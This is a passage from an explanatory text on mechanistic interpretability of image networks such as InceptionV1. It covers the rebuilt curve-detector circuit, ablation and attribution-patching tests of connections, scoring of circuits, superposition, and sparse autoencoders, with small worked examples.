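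The researchers call this a clean-room reimplementation, a term from software, where engineers recreate a program from a description of what it does, without copying its code. Olah likewise set the weights without looking up those of InceptionV1. The ideas behind the rebuild did come from studying InceptionV1, because the purpose was to test the researchers' understanding of it. The handmade network is therefore not evidence that someone starting afresh would arrive at the same algorithm.

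The researchers then drew curves with many radii and orientations and recorded the responses of the handmade and learned neurons. *Curve Circuits* reports that the handmade neurons "approximate the natural ones" across this range. The comparison is demanding because a crude edge detector would not reproduce how the learned neurons' responses vary with radius and orientation.

The handmade detectors were less robust to colour and texture than the learned ones, probably because the program left out some of the learned network's inputs. According to *Curve Circuits*, shape detectors in InceptionV1 use increasingly sophisticated information about colour and texture from one layer to the next, as in the contrast-to-line circuit. A network that implements only the sequence of edges, lines and curves would lack many of these inputs. If that explains the difference, the learned neurons rely partly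 on these inputs to work on photographs, and the short description of the pathway omits them.

The rebuild shows that the described algorithm is enough to detect drawn curves. If the explanation had left out something essential, such as a way to distinguish an arch from a bowl, the handmade neurons would have responded to the wrong curves. The rebuild also shows that the algorithm can run in the same kind of layers as InceptionV1's, which use weighted sums and ReLUs.

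Matching outputs do not prove that the learned neurons use only the handmade network's algorithm, because two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways. A lookup table that stored the right response for every drawn curve would match perfectly without explaining how the neurons compute their responses. The handmade network is much better evidence than a lookup table because its steps match weights that researchers have seen in InceptionV1. But that evidence comes from the weight diagrams, and the comparison of outputs adds little to it.

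The comparison also cannot reveal a second function that drawn curves do not trigger. A more direct check would be to run both networks on the photographs that excite 3b:379 even though a person sees no suitable curve in them. If the learned neuron fired on any of these and the handmade one did not, the explanation would be incomplete.

*Causal scrubbing*, a set of posts about testing explanations of neural networks, notes that many explanations are meant to account for how a network achieves a low error on its task. It cites the work on curve detectors as an example that uses a different measure, the response to artificial images. A rebuild can do well on that measure without showing how much of the network's accuracy on photographs it would preserve.

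Replacing the learned neurons in InceptionV1 with the handmade ones would address this, because the later layers would then have to work with the handmade neurons' outputs. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah says that this is possible and calls it "a very high standard for understanding systems". He gives no figures for how well the altered network classifies photographs. Since the handmade neurons handle colour and texture less well, the network would probably lose some accuracy, and the size of that loss would indicate how much the short description leaves out.

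Olah also told 80,000 Hours that 50,000 parameters was probably the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood, at a time when the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Another obstacle is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023) cites the rebuilt curve circuit as a sign of how well the curve detectors stand up to investigation, but warns that until researchers understand how features overlap, a network may always behave in ways nobody expects. For example, a curve detector could also weakly represent part of an unrelated feature through the small weights that the handmade network leaves at zero.

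## Testing whether a connection does the work

A large positive weight from a curve detector to a circle detector suggests that the curve detector's firing makes the circle detector fire more. Neither the weight nor the handmade network in *Curve Circuits* shows whether the trained network relies on such a connection. To find out, researchers have to measure or change the trained network. They can calculate what each input contributes on one image, remove the earlier neuron, cut a single connection, or predict the effect of editing the weights and then edit them. Each of these tests rules out more alternative explanations than the one before it.

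### Contributions on a single image

The simplest test multiplies the earlier neuron's activation by the weight connecting it to the later neuron. When no bottleneck lies between the two layers, the products for all the earlier neurons plus the bias add up exactly to the later neuron's value before the ReLU. An earlier neuron with zero activation contributes zero, however large its weight.

Testing a connection on an image misses inhibition by things the image does not contain. On a clean circle, the toy circle detector's negative weights contribute zero, so someone who studied only pictures of circles would conclude that the weights were useless.

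Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, found that this kind of inhibition is common in networks trained on ImageNet. For each channel in a late layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch chosen because it activated the channel least. The random patch is an important control because any pasted square makes a photograph look odd. The experiment shows that the inhibition is real, but it doesn't identify the weights responsible. Hesse and colleagues recommend calculating contributions on images from other categories too, where the inhibiting content is present.

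### Removing the earlier neuron

Ablation means replacing a neuron's output with a fixed value, running the rest of the network again and recording what changes. In the toy model, setting the top-arc detector to zero lowers the circle detector's total for a full circle from 4 to 3. In InceptionV1, ablation has an advantage over multiplying weights because it includes the effect of the bottleneck's ReLU.

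The choice of replacement value can affect the test result. Zero is the simplest choice, but it can be an unusual value for a neuron that is always active. If a neuron's activation varies between 8 and 12, and later neurons have biases suited to that range, replacing it with zero gives them an input far outside what they usually receive. Using the mean, such as 10, removes the variation but keeps the usual level. The median does much the same but is less sensitive to a few extreme activations.

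Suppose a curve detector outputs 20 in one case out of ten and 0 in the rest. Its median is 0, so zero ablation and median ablation are the same. Its mean is 2, a value it never has, so mean ablation would give the next layer a weak curve signal at every position. This may help explain a result in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), where replacing channels with zero did much less damage than replacing them with their means in convolutional networks trained on small photographs.

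Work on transformers often favours other replacements. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends replacing an activation with its mean or with its value on another input (resampling), because both keep the network closer to its usual activity. Both preserve any information that is constant across the dataset. If every photograph shows a wheel, replacing a wheel detector's output with its mean removes very little information about wheels. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also tests a constant found by optimisation. No single value means "absent" for every neuron, so results should be reported with the replacement and dataset used.

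### Cutting one connection

Removing a neuron affects everything that depends on it. Curve detectors feed spiral detectors as well as circle detectors, so if a network's score for "wheel" falls after someone removes a curve detector, the circle detector's lost input may not be the reason.

To cut only one connection, researchers calculate the later neuron as if the earlier one had its replacement value, while every other neuron still receives the real value. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) defines the operation this way for both zero and mean replacement. In a small example, a curve detector c has an activation of 4, a circle detector r depends on it, and the wheel score s depends on both:

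r = ReLU(c − 1)

s = r + 0.5 × c

In the intact network, r is 3 and s is 5. Removing c lowers s to 0. Cutting only the connection from c to r lowers r to 0 but leaves c's direct contribution of 2, so s falls to 2. The route through the circle detector therefore accounts for 3 of the 5 points. If the researcher measures only r, the two tests give the same answer, because c has no other route to r. The same is true of a curve detector in mixed3b and a circle detector in mixed4a.

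Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, applied such cuts to vision transformers. The components of these networks add their outputs to a shared running total, so it is possible to change what one component receives from another and nothing else. For replacement values, the team used a second version of each photograph, in which software had removed the object and filled in the gap. The input to component v is then:

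input(v) = Σ [ k × r(u, photograph) + (1 − k) × r(u, altered photograph) ], summed over earlier components u

Here r is the output of component u, and k is 1 if the researchers keep a connection and 0 if they cut it.

This replacement makes the test likely to miss connections that carry only information about the background. Their values are nearly the same in both versions, so cutting them changes little. Żukowska and colleagues regard this as a benefit because they want to find the pathways that recognise the object. But if a network partly recognises crocodiles by the water around them, the resulting circuit will leave that out.

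### Editing weights after making a prediction

A drop in a neuron's activity after an ablation is weak evidence for a detailed explanation, since many kinds of damage would lower it. A prediction about which images the neuron will respond to differently, and which it will respond to as before, is much less likely to come true by chance.

If all the weights connecting the top-arc detector to the toy circle detector are deleted, the circle detector's total for a full circle should fall from 4 to 3, while its total for a circle with its top missing should stay at 3. Rotating every grid of weights by 180 degrees should make the circle detector respond to evolutes and ignore circles. If the real circle detector behaved this way, it would be hard to argue that its curve inputs were incidental.

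In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues left this kind of test of their dog head circuit to a later article. Some recent studies run similar tests, but change activations instead of weights. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) replaced the outputs of selected components with their means and checked whether the network's predictions moved in the expected direction. For comparison, the study repeated the ablation ten times with random components from the same layers.

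Żukowska and colleagues looked for the connections that let written words mislead CLIP, such as the name of another object on a photograph. If they had found the right ones, suppressing the signal there should stop the words from misleading the model without harming ordinary recognition. With the signal suppressed, large text misled the model in 2.8% of attacks, down from 39.1%, while accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing random circuits of the same size did not have this effect. The large drop in successful attacks and the small drop in accuracy are together better evidence that they found the right connections than either result alone.

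### Estimating many cuts at once

The 480 neurons of mixed3b and the 512 of mixed4a form 245,760 pairs, and testing every pair on many photographs would take a long time. Attribution patching estimates the results from gradients. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* scores the connection from u to d as:

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′)

Here m is the quantity of interest, such as the score for a category, and u′ is the value that replaces u, in this case the median. The first factor is how fast m changes with d, the second is how fast d changes with u, and the third is how much u would change.

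Suppose u is 5, u′ is 1, d = ReLU(2u − 3) and m = 3d. The gradients are 3 and 2, so the estimated effect is 3 × 2 × 4 = 24. When u is actually replaced with 1, d falls from 7 to 0, so the true effect is a fall of 21 in m. The estimate is too high because it includes a further fall in d from 0 to −1, which the ReLU prevents.

It can also miss an effect completely. Take:

d = ReLU(2a − 3b), with a = b = 1

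The total before the ReLU is −1, so d is 0. A tiny change in a or b leaves d at 0, so both gradients are zero and attribution patching gives both connections a score of zero. Yet removing b raises d to 2, which shows that b was inhibiting d. Missing this inhibition is a serious problem when tracing shape detectors, since inhibition is part of what makes them selective.

A common remedy is to average the gradient over a series of steps between the replacement and the real value. If b moves from 0 to 1 while a stays at 1, the gradient is −3 for the first two thirds of the way and 0 after that, so the average is −2, which matches the true effect of b. But the average depends on the path the inputs take. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes moving the whole input from an altered version to the original, so a and b may change together. If both rise from 0 to 1 at the same rate, the total is negative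 all the way and the average gradient is still zero.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a correction based on the curvature of m, which accounts for most of the error when m changes smoothly. It would not help in this example, because a ReLU has no curvature on either side of its corner. *AtP* (2024) addresses another way to miss effects, when a direct route and an indirect route nearly cancel. It blocks the gradient through one later layer at a time, so that the remaining route becomes visible.

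The errors in attribution patching are large enough to matter in practice. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimates with the effects of real replacements in a language model. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. In the vision transformers that Żukowska and colleagues tested, circuits chosen with plain gradients were hardly better than random ones, though averaging the gradients helped. Attribution patching is useful for shortlisting connections, but those connections still need to be tested by actually cutting them.

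### Scoring a whole circuit

A circuit contains many connections, and researchers usually want to know how well they work together. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses three measures. In the formulas, G is the full network, C is the circuit, G∖C is the network without the circuit, and ∅ is the network with everything replaced:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)]

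completeness = [m(G∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)]

causality = average of Δd / d

Faithfulness is the share of the network's score that remains when only the circuit works normally, and should ideally be 1. Completeness is the share that remains when the circuit is removed. It should be close to 0, so the study reports 1 minus completeness. To measure causality, the researchers ablate the circuit's features in one layer and measure how much the activity of each of the circuit's later features falls (Δd), as a proportion of that feature's original activity (d).

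Suppose the full network gives a category a score of 10 and the empty one gives it 2. If the circuit alone gives 8, its faithfulness is (8 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.75. If the network without the circuit gives 3, completeness is (3 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.125. If ablating an early layer of the circuit lowers one later feature from 4 to 1 and another from 2 to 1, causality is the average of the fractional drops, 0.75 and 0.5, which is 0.625.

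The third measure is necessary because a circuit can produce the right answer through the wrong steps. For example, a wheel score might be the sum of a circle detector and a spoke detector, which each output 3 in the intact network. When only the circuit is left, the circle detector loses some inhibition and rises to 5, while the spoke detector loses some excitation and falls to 1. The sum is still 6, so faithfulness is a perfect 1 although both intermediate values are wrong. A high causality value would show that earlier features in the circuit drive these two detectors, but not that their activations are correct. Checking that requires comparing them with the activations in the intact network.

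A circuit's accuracy can be even more misleading. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) selected a circuit for each of 100 categories in ResNet-101 and set all other channels to zero. On photographs of their own categories, the circuits were right 95% of the time, while the full network was right 78% of the time, so they must have disagreed with the network on at least 17% of the photographs. The test also used only photographs of each circuit's own category, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would have scored 100% on crocodiles. The result shows that the circuits contain enough to produce the answer, but not that they work the way the network does.

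*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives circuits two separate scores. One rewards good performance, and the other penalises any departure from the full network's behaviour, including performing better than it. Both scores cover a range of circuit sizes, so a method cannot look good just because someone picked a favourable size.

None of these numbers means much without a random circuit of equal size. Removing enough of any network will damage it, and keeping enough of it will preserve some of its behaviour. The comparison for a standard vision transformer shows how far chance alone can go:

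| Measure | Random features | Selected features |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 30.2% | 94.1% |
| 1 − completeness | 78.1% | 99.6% |
| Causality | 35.6% | 54.5% |

Random features achieved 78%, so that score alone is not good evidence that a circuit was necessary. The selected features did clearly better than random ones on faithfulness and more modestly better on causality. When circuits were built from single neurons instead of features, those chosen by plain gradients had a faithfulness of 23.0%, slightly below the 24.9% of random ones.

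Beating random circuits is still a low standard. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 language model circuits ranked above all 100 random circuits of the same size. A random selection may consist mostly of neurons that are inactive on the images being tested, and almost any sensible choice would do better. The comparison is fairer if the random neurons come from the same layers as the circuit's neurons and have similar activity.

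### When other neurons compensate

An ablation can also make an important neuron look useless. In this example, a normally supplies all of d's activity, and b is a backup that a inhibits:

d = a + ReLU(b − a), with a = b = 1

With a in place, the backup is inactive and d is 1. Removing a activates the backup, so d stays at 1. Cutting only the direct connection from a to d leaves the backup inactive, and d falls to 0. In this case the narrower test is better because it reveals the connection's effect on d.

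Researchers have documented such compensation, known as self-repair, mainly in language models. It can be spread across many neurons. In one case in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), the 1,000 last-layer neurons that compensated most accounted for only about half of the total change in that layer. It is unknown how much self-repair happens among the curve and circle detectors of InceptionV1.

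*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) suggests changing a component's signal gradually, from its normal value through zero to its reverse, because a single removal can't show whether a backup responds in proportion or switches on at a threshold. In the example above, setting a to 0.5 leaves d at 1 because the backup supplies the other half. If the backup switched on only when a was close to zero, d would fall to 0.5 when a was 0.5 and return to 1 when a was removed completely.

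### Inputs the network has never met

Networks trained on whole photographs aren't prepared for images or activations with pieces missing. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out 75 small squares in photographs shifted ResNet-50's answers towards categories such as "crossword" and "jigsaw puzzle". The black squares had added a pattern of their own as well as removing information. A vision transformer was affected less because the researchers could leave out pieces of the image instead of painting over them.

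If someone zeroes all the curve detectors in a network but leaves the line detectors active, the next layer receives a combination of activations that no photograph produces. Its response may then reflect both the unusual input and the loss of the curves.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reviews remedies for this bias. Filling the gaps with realistic content is complicated and can introduce new artefacts. Retraining the network on incomplete images takes a lot of compute and produces a different network from the one being explained.

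*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* partly defends mean ablation. Unnatural activations outside a circuit matter only if the circuit depends on them, and they should usually hurt its performance, so a good score is unlikely to be an accident. This argument is reasonable for scores on a whole task, but weaker when a researcher takes a drop in performance as proof that one neuron was important, because the unnatural activations could themselves have caused the drop. The same study found that even one of the two conditions of causal scrubbing, a stricter test, was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

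### Results that depend on the test

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the better of two equally large circuits in a language model gets the higher faithfulness score. They counted a circuit as better if it gave the right answer more often on new prompts. For most tasks, the right answer was the one the intact model gave. On a year-comparison task, the worse circuit scored higher in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts and in 53.4% when they were zeros. But on another task, comparisons with a published circuit went wrong less often with zeros (3.9% of cases) than with means (33.9%).

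The comparison somewhat favours resampling, because Geng and colleagues also used resampling when they measured the answers on new prompts. Even so, the circuits stayed the same, and changing the replacement was enough to change which one looked better.

The researchers attribute the errors to the altered signals outside a circuit. To test this, they took 100 pairs ranked wrongly by faithfulness and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough. A circuit may therefore depend on a few inputs that a diagram omits as irrelevant.

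The choice of images also affects which circuit is found. Żukowska and colleagues searched for a category's circuit more than once, using different photographs. The overlap between the circuits, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit, was between 0.6 and 0.8. Two circuits of equal size would therefore share roughly 75% to 89% of their connections. The team suggests that the network has several partly overlapping ways to recognise the same thing, though some of the difference could come from the search itself.

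Anani and colleagues deal with this by repeating the search on 1,000 random subsets of the photographs and keeping only the neurons that almost every search selects. With their standard settings, adding, removing or swapping one photograph provably doesn't change the result. For the category "digital watch", the neurons that dropped out responded mostly to hands and wrists, while those that remained responded to watch faces and dials. The guarantee covers only stability, so the method will still leave out an inhibitory neuron if the scoring overlooks it on every subset.

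## Object parts, and neurons that carry several concepts

In the middle layers of InceptionV1, neurons respond to snouts, wheels and heads as well as to shapes. The connections between them are still small grids of weights, and a person can read some of these in the same way as the ring in a circle detector's weights. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues describe a dog head circuit and a car detector. The layer after the car detector also contains a case where reading one neuron at a time no longer works.

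### Dogs facing left and right

About a hundred of ImageNet's categories are dog breeds, and InceptionV1 devotes many neurons to parts of dogs. One circuit for dog heads spans four layers. Two mirrored pathways run through three of those layers, one for dogs facing left and one for dogs facing right, and the pathways inhibit each other at each step. Both then excite neurons that respond to a dog head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

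In a simplified version, l is the evidence for a left-facing head, such as a snout pointing left, and r is the evidence for a right-facing one:

left = ReLU(l − r)

right = ReLU(r − l)

head = left + right

| Picture | l | r | head | l + r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog facing left | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Dog facing right | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Jumble of dog parts | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

The last column shows a cruder detector that adds up dog parts regardless of direction and scores the jumble highest. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training found the more elaborate solution. The inhibition in the real network is probably weaker than in this version, so a jumble might reduce the response without eliminating it.

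The formula is the same as for boundary detectors, so expanded weights can fail here too, by making the head detector appear unaffected by snouts.

The weights also have a spatial pattern. Some neurons detect a head together with a neck, and head detectors excite them only from the side where the head belongs. In the last step, left-facing and right-facing heads excite the final neuron from regions that extend from the centre in different directions, so the snouts converge on the same point.

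The two pathways have mirrored weights. Olah and colleagues report in their article on equivariance that rotated families become less prominent in the middle layers while mirrored pairs become common, presumably because photographs show dogs facing both ways but seldom upside down. Another mirrored pair detects a person beside an animal. Human detectors excite each of these neurons on the person's side and inhibit it on the other, and dog detectors inhibit it on the person's side. Someone who understands one neuron of the pair can understand the other by flipping the grids.

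The published evidence for the dog head circuit consists of diagrams. More direct routes also run from parts of the head to the later head detectors, bypassing the left and right pathways, and *Zoom In* does not measure how much each route contributes. If the direct routes were strong, the final neuron would respond even to jumbled dog parts. Showing it pictures of rearranged parts would be an easy way to test this.

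### A car spread over dog detectors

A neuron in mixed4c detects cars. Wheel detectors excite it at the bottom of its grid and car window detectors excite it at the top, so it combines parts by position, as a circle detector does.

The next layer has no such neuron. Instead, the car detector excites several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Someone who read only the weights might conclude that InceptionV1 uses cars as evidence for dogs.

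Olah and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Their main example is neuron 55 of mixed4e, or 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualization produces a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate images, which is evidence against the neuron responding to some subtle property they share. The final dog head neuron differs because its two cases are views of the same kind of object.

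Polysemantic neurons make weights harder to interpret because a weight multiplies the earlier neuron's output regardless of what caused that output. A large weight from 4e:55 might exist because cat faces are useful to the later neuron, but car fronts then excite the later neuron too. If both neurons have five meanings, one weight stands for 5 × 5 = 25 possible connections, and the weight's value alone does not show which of them are useful.

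### Splitting a neuron by what drives it

One way to separate a neuron's meanings is to look at which earlier neurons make it fire each time. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) did this for neurons near the end of several ResNets. For each of the 100 images that activated a neuron most, they multiplied every earlier neuron's activation by the gradient of the chosen neuron with respect to that activation. They then sorted the 100 lists of contributions into two clusters and treated each cluster as a "virtual" neuron with its own inputs. One neuron split into a detector for hairy dogs and a detector for mazes.

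Dreyer and colleagues judged the clusters by using CLIP to measure how similar the image patches within each one looked. Clustering by contributions gave more uniform groups than clustering by the activity of the neuron's own layer, which also reflects everything else in the picture. But the method always returns as many clusters as the researcher asks for, even for a neuron with only one meaning. It also starts from the most activating images, which account for little of a typical neuron's effect on the network.

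Hamblin and colleagues had earlier used pruning for the same purpose. They took a neuron that responded to both terriers and metal cylinders and searched for a separate set of incoming weight grids for each, keeping between 50% and 0.5% of the relevant grids. Both methods separate a neuron's inputs by concept but not its outputs, because a single grid of weights still connects it to each later neuron, whichever concept it is responding to.

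### More features than neurons

*Zoom In* attributes this mixing to superposition, which lets a network use fewer neurons as long as the features that share a neuron seldom occur together.

Suppose a layer has four neurons. Each outputs 1 for a different kind of dog, and all four output 0.5 for a car. A later car detector weights each output by 0.5 and has a bias of −0.5.

| Picture | Outputs of the four neurons | Car detector |
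|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One kind of dog | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Two kinds of dog at once | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 |

Four neurons now carry five features. A later neuron can also detect the first kind of dog by subtracting the average of the other three neurons' outputs from the first neuron's, which gives 1 for that dog and 0 for a car. The scheme fails when two kinds of dog appear at the same position, because the car detector then responds as it would to a car.

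*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes this error in general terms. If each feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1 and an activation aᵢ, then reading the layer along the direction of feature j gives:

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ × (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over the other features i

The sum is called interference. In the example, the car direction has an overlap of 0.5 with each dog direction, so two dogs together give a reading of 1 along the car direction, the same as one car. Larger layers have much more room. A space with n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

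Some overlap is unavoidable. ResNet-18 computes 1,000 category scores from 512 numbers, so the 1,000 directions it uses can't all be perpendicular. On ordinary photographs, few features are active at once and the interference stays small, but an attacker can design an image that activates an unusual combination. In the small models of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), the number of features per dimension correlated almost perfectly with vulnerability to such attacks (r ≈ 0.99). The models differed in how rare their features were, which affects both quantities, so the correlation alone doesn't show that one causes the other.

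The ReLU lets a single number store two non-negative features that are never active together. If the number is f₁ − f₂, ReLU(f₁ − f₂) recovers the first feature and ReLU(f₂ − f₁) recovers the second. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this kind of decoding becomes nearly perfect as the features become rarer, while any purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

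Shi and colleagues also point out that a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If a layer of two neurons represents one feature as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so the features do not interfere. This is harder after a ReLU, where no output is negative, because two patterns of non-negative outputs are perpendicular only if they share no active neurons. Polysemanticity without superposition would then need features that lower some neurons' activity below its usual level. So 4e:55 suggests superposition but does not prove it.

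The car is a better example because InceptionV1 had already separated cars from dogs in mixed4c, so the mixing one layer later cannot be due to difficulty in telling them apart. The reason may be a shortage of neurons. Training wider versions of the network and checking whether they keep a separate neuron for cars would help to test this.

### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

If features are directions that overlap, researchers need a way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder learns them from a layer's activity. Let x be the list of neuron outputs at one position in the picture. The autoencoder computes feature activations fᵢ and rebuilds x from them:

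fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) × dᵢ

The encoder direction eᵢ and the constant cᵢ determine when feature i is active, and the decoder direction dᵢ is the pattern of neuron activity that it stands for. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty:

λ × Σ fᵢ(x) × ‖dᵢ‖

A larger λ pushes the autoencoder to describe each position with less total feature activity, usually in fewer features.

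For *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained such autoencoders on the five early layers. The mixed3b autoencoder covered the 96 neurons of the 5 × 5 branch and had eight times as many features. Most positions in a photograph produce little activity, so Gorton sampled positions in proportion to their activity and trained on five billion samples in total.

Some features were clearer than any neuron. Neuron 44 of conv2d1, which the Circuits team could not categorise, split into features for brightness gradients, colour contrasts and edges. Neuron 376 of mixed3b, which responds to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

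Gorton also tested the curve features with drawn curves of many orientations and radii, as Cammarata and colleagues had done for neurons. Some features matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations in the gaps between them. The smaller gaps may be easy to fill, because adding the outputs of two neighbouring curve detectors gives a direction that responds between them if their ranges overlap. This would not work for a large gap where both neighbours barely respond, so features there are better evidence that other neurons carry the missing curves.

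The form of the penalty helps explain why the double-curve feature of neuron 359 in mixed3b shrank in favour of two single-curve features as Gorton raised λ. Suppose one of the curves makes neuron 359 output 3 and another neuron output 4. A single feature for this pattern has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, while two features, one for each neuron, have a total length of 3 + 4 = 7. Raising λ increases the penalty saved by giving each curve its own feature. Because the penalty itself favours splitting, the shrinking is only modest evidence that the network treats the two curves as separate features. It would be stronger evidence if later neurons were shown to treat the two curves differently.

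*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* is, by its own description, a very early report that rests on examples. Autoencoder results in general also call for caution, because in experiments described by Shi and colleagues, autoencoders whose directions had hardly moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Testing with drawn curves is more demanding than many of these evaluations because it checks a specific prediction about each feature.

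### Features that cross branches

In autoencoders trained on all of mixed3b, many features were spread across branches. Gorton had assumed that each feature would stay within the branch with the most suitable window. The most specialised features had about 80% of their positive weight on neurons of the 5 × 5 branch, which contains a fifth of the layer's neurons, while others had almost none there. In a preliminary experiment on mixed5b, near the end of the network, most features were spread across branches.

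The curve features found earlier are still valid, but an autoencoder trained on one branch will miss features that span several. The connections of these features are also harder to trace. Each feature gets its input through 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 windows and a pooling step, so its connection to an earlier feature combines grids of different sizes.

### The weight between two features

The formula for the weight between two directions also applies to features from sparse autoencoders. At each relative position in the window:

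V[i, j] = dᵢ W eⱼ

Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of the earlier feature, W holds the weights between the two layers' neurons at that position, and eⱼ is the encoder direction of the later feature. According to *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), a study of language models, a feature's decoder direction describes what it adds to the network's activity, and its encoder direction describes what activates it. A connection runs from what the earlier feature adds to what activates the later one. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) multiplies a similar product by the earlier feature's activation to get that feature's contribution on a particular input.

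A circle detector that uses the double curve neuron shows the benefit. Suppose neuron 359 responds to both the top arc and the right-hand arc of a circle, neuron A responds only to the top arc, and neuron B only to the right-hand arc. With the neurons in the order (359, A, B), the top arc feature is (1, 1, 0) and the right arc feature is (1, 0, 1). The circle detector at the later end of the connection is a single neuron, so it needs no encoder direction.

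| Position in the circle detector's window | Weight from 359 | Weight from A | Weight from B | Weight from top arc feature | Weight from right arc feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Right | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The weights between features form the expected ring, in which each arc contributes only at its proper position, whereas with weights between neurons, other inputs have to cancel neuron 359's response to the wrong arc. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation would be a good way to find out how the real circle detector uses neuron 359.

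Between two autoencoder features, the product is only an approximation. The later autoencoder takes its input after the ReLU, which the formula leaves out. If an earlier feature changes one later neuron's total by +3 and another's by −3, and the encoder adds the two, V is 0. But if both totals started at zero, the ReLU turns the −3 into 0, and the encoder's sum is 3. Bottlenecks and pooling add further non-linear steps. The autoencoder's reconstruction is also imperfect, and whatever it leaves out still passes through the weights.

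The encoder can be more complicated than the formula assumes. Zhou and colleagues describe a variant for image networks whose encoder takes input from neighbouring positions as well as the position it describes, while the decoder is the same at every position. To connect these features, researchers would also have to combine the weights with the encoder's grid. For example, a 5 × 5 convolution followed by a 3 × 3 encoder would give a 7 × 7 connection.

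### Connections that the network does not need

Knowing the exact feature directions would still leave a problem, because superposition affects the weights too. Suppose the next layer copies the outputs of the four dog neurons. The weight from a dog feature to the car feature in the copy is then 0.5, even though dogs are unrelated to cars. Olah and colleagues studied weights like this, called interference weights, in toy models in 2025.

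With eight features per neuron in both layers, the 245,760 pairs of neurons between mixed3b and mixed4a would correspond to about 15.7 million pairs of features, far more than training can adjust independently.

One way to separate useful connections from interference is to remove each weight and measure whether the network gets worse, but this takes a lot of computation. Another could be to train the same network twice from different random starts and compare the weights. In a simple case with a toy model, only the useful weights matched across the two versions. Applying this to InceptionV1 would require matching the features of two separately trained networks, and a useful connection might still take a different form in each.

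In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner and colleagues rewrote a real one-layer language model as weights between features and other readable units, which turned its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. They estimate that more of these weights help the model than the original had parameters. Keeping 90% of the total benefit would take about 2.4% of the weights, and keeping 99% would take 13.6%. Removing interference therefore helps, but millions of connections would remain to interpret. Turner and colleagues suspect that better features would help more than a better way of ranking the weights.

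### Linking features by ablation

Bozoukov used a different method to connect features in layers mixed4b to mixed4d of InceptionV1. The autoencoders covered whole layers, had 16 features per neuron and kept only the 32 most active features at each position, which removes the need for a sparsity penalty. To link an earlier feature to a later one, Bozoukov ablated the activity most closely related to the earlier feature and found the activity in the next layer that changed most. Bozoukov then chose the later feature whose direction was most similar to that activity.

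In the resulting circuit, features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b feed into one animal feature in mixed4c, which feeds into a mixed4d feature for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dog legs. The circuit combines left and right much like the dog head circuit does. Each feature draws mainly on neurons in its layer's 5 × 5 branch, though the animal feature has only about 40% of its norm there.

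Ablation takes the ReLUs into account, but Bozoukov reports no effect sizes and no comparison with randomly chosen features, so the strength of these links is unknown. Bozoukov also chose the later feature by similarity, and the feature closest to a pattern of activity may not be the one that the ablation changed. The mixed4c feature is described as animal faces in one place and as animals near the bottom of the picture in another. The circuit is best treated as a hypothesis, which researchers could test by cutting individual connections.

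### Splitting the weights into parts

Most of this work first finds features in the activity and then traces how the weights connect them. Another approach is to split the weights directly. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) writes a network's weights as a sum of components and looks for components such that only a few are needed for any given input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) builds each weight matrix from simple pieces that each read from one direction and write to another.

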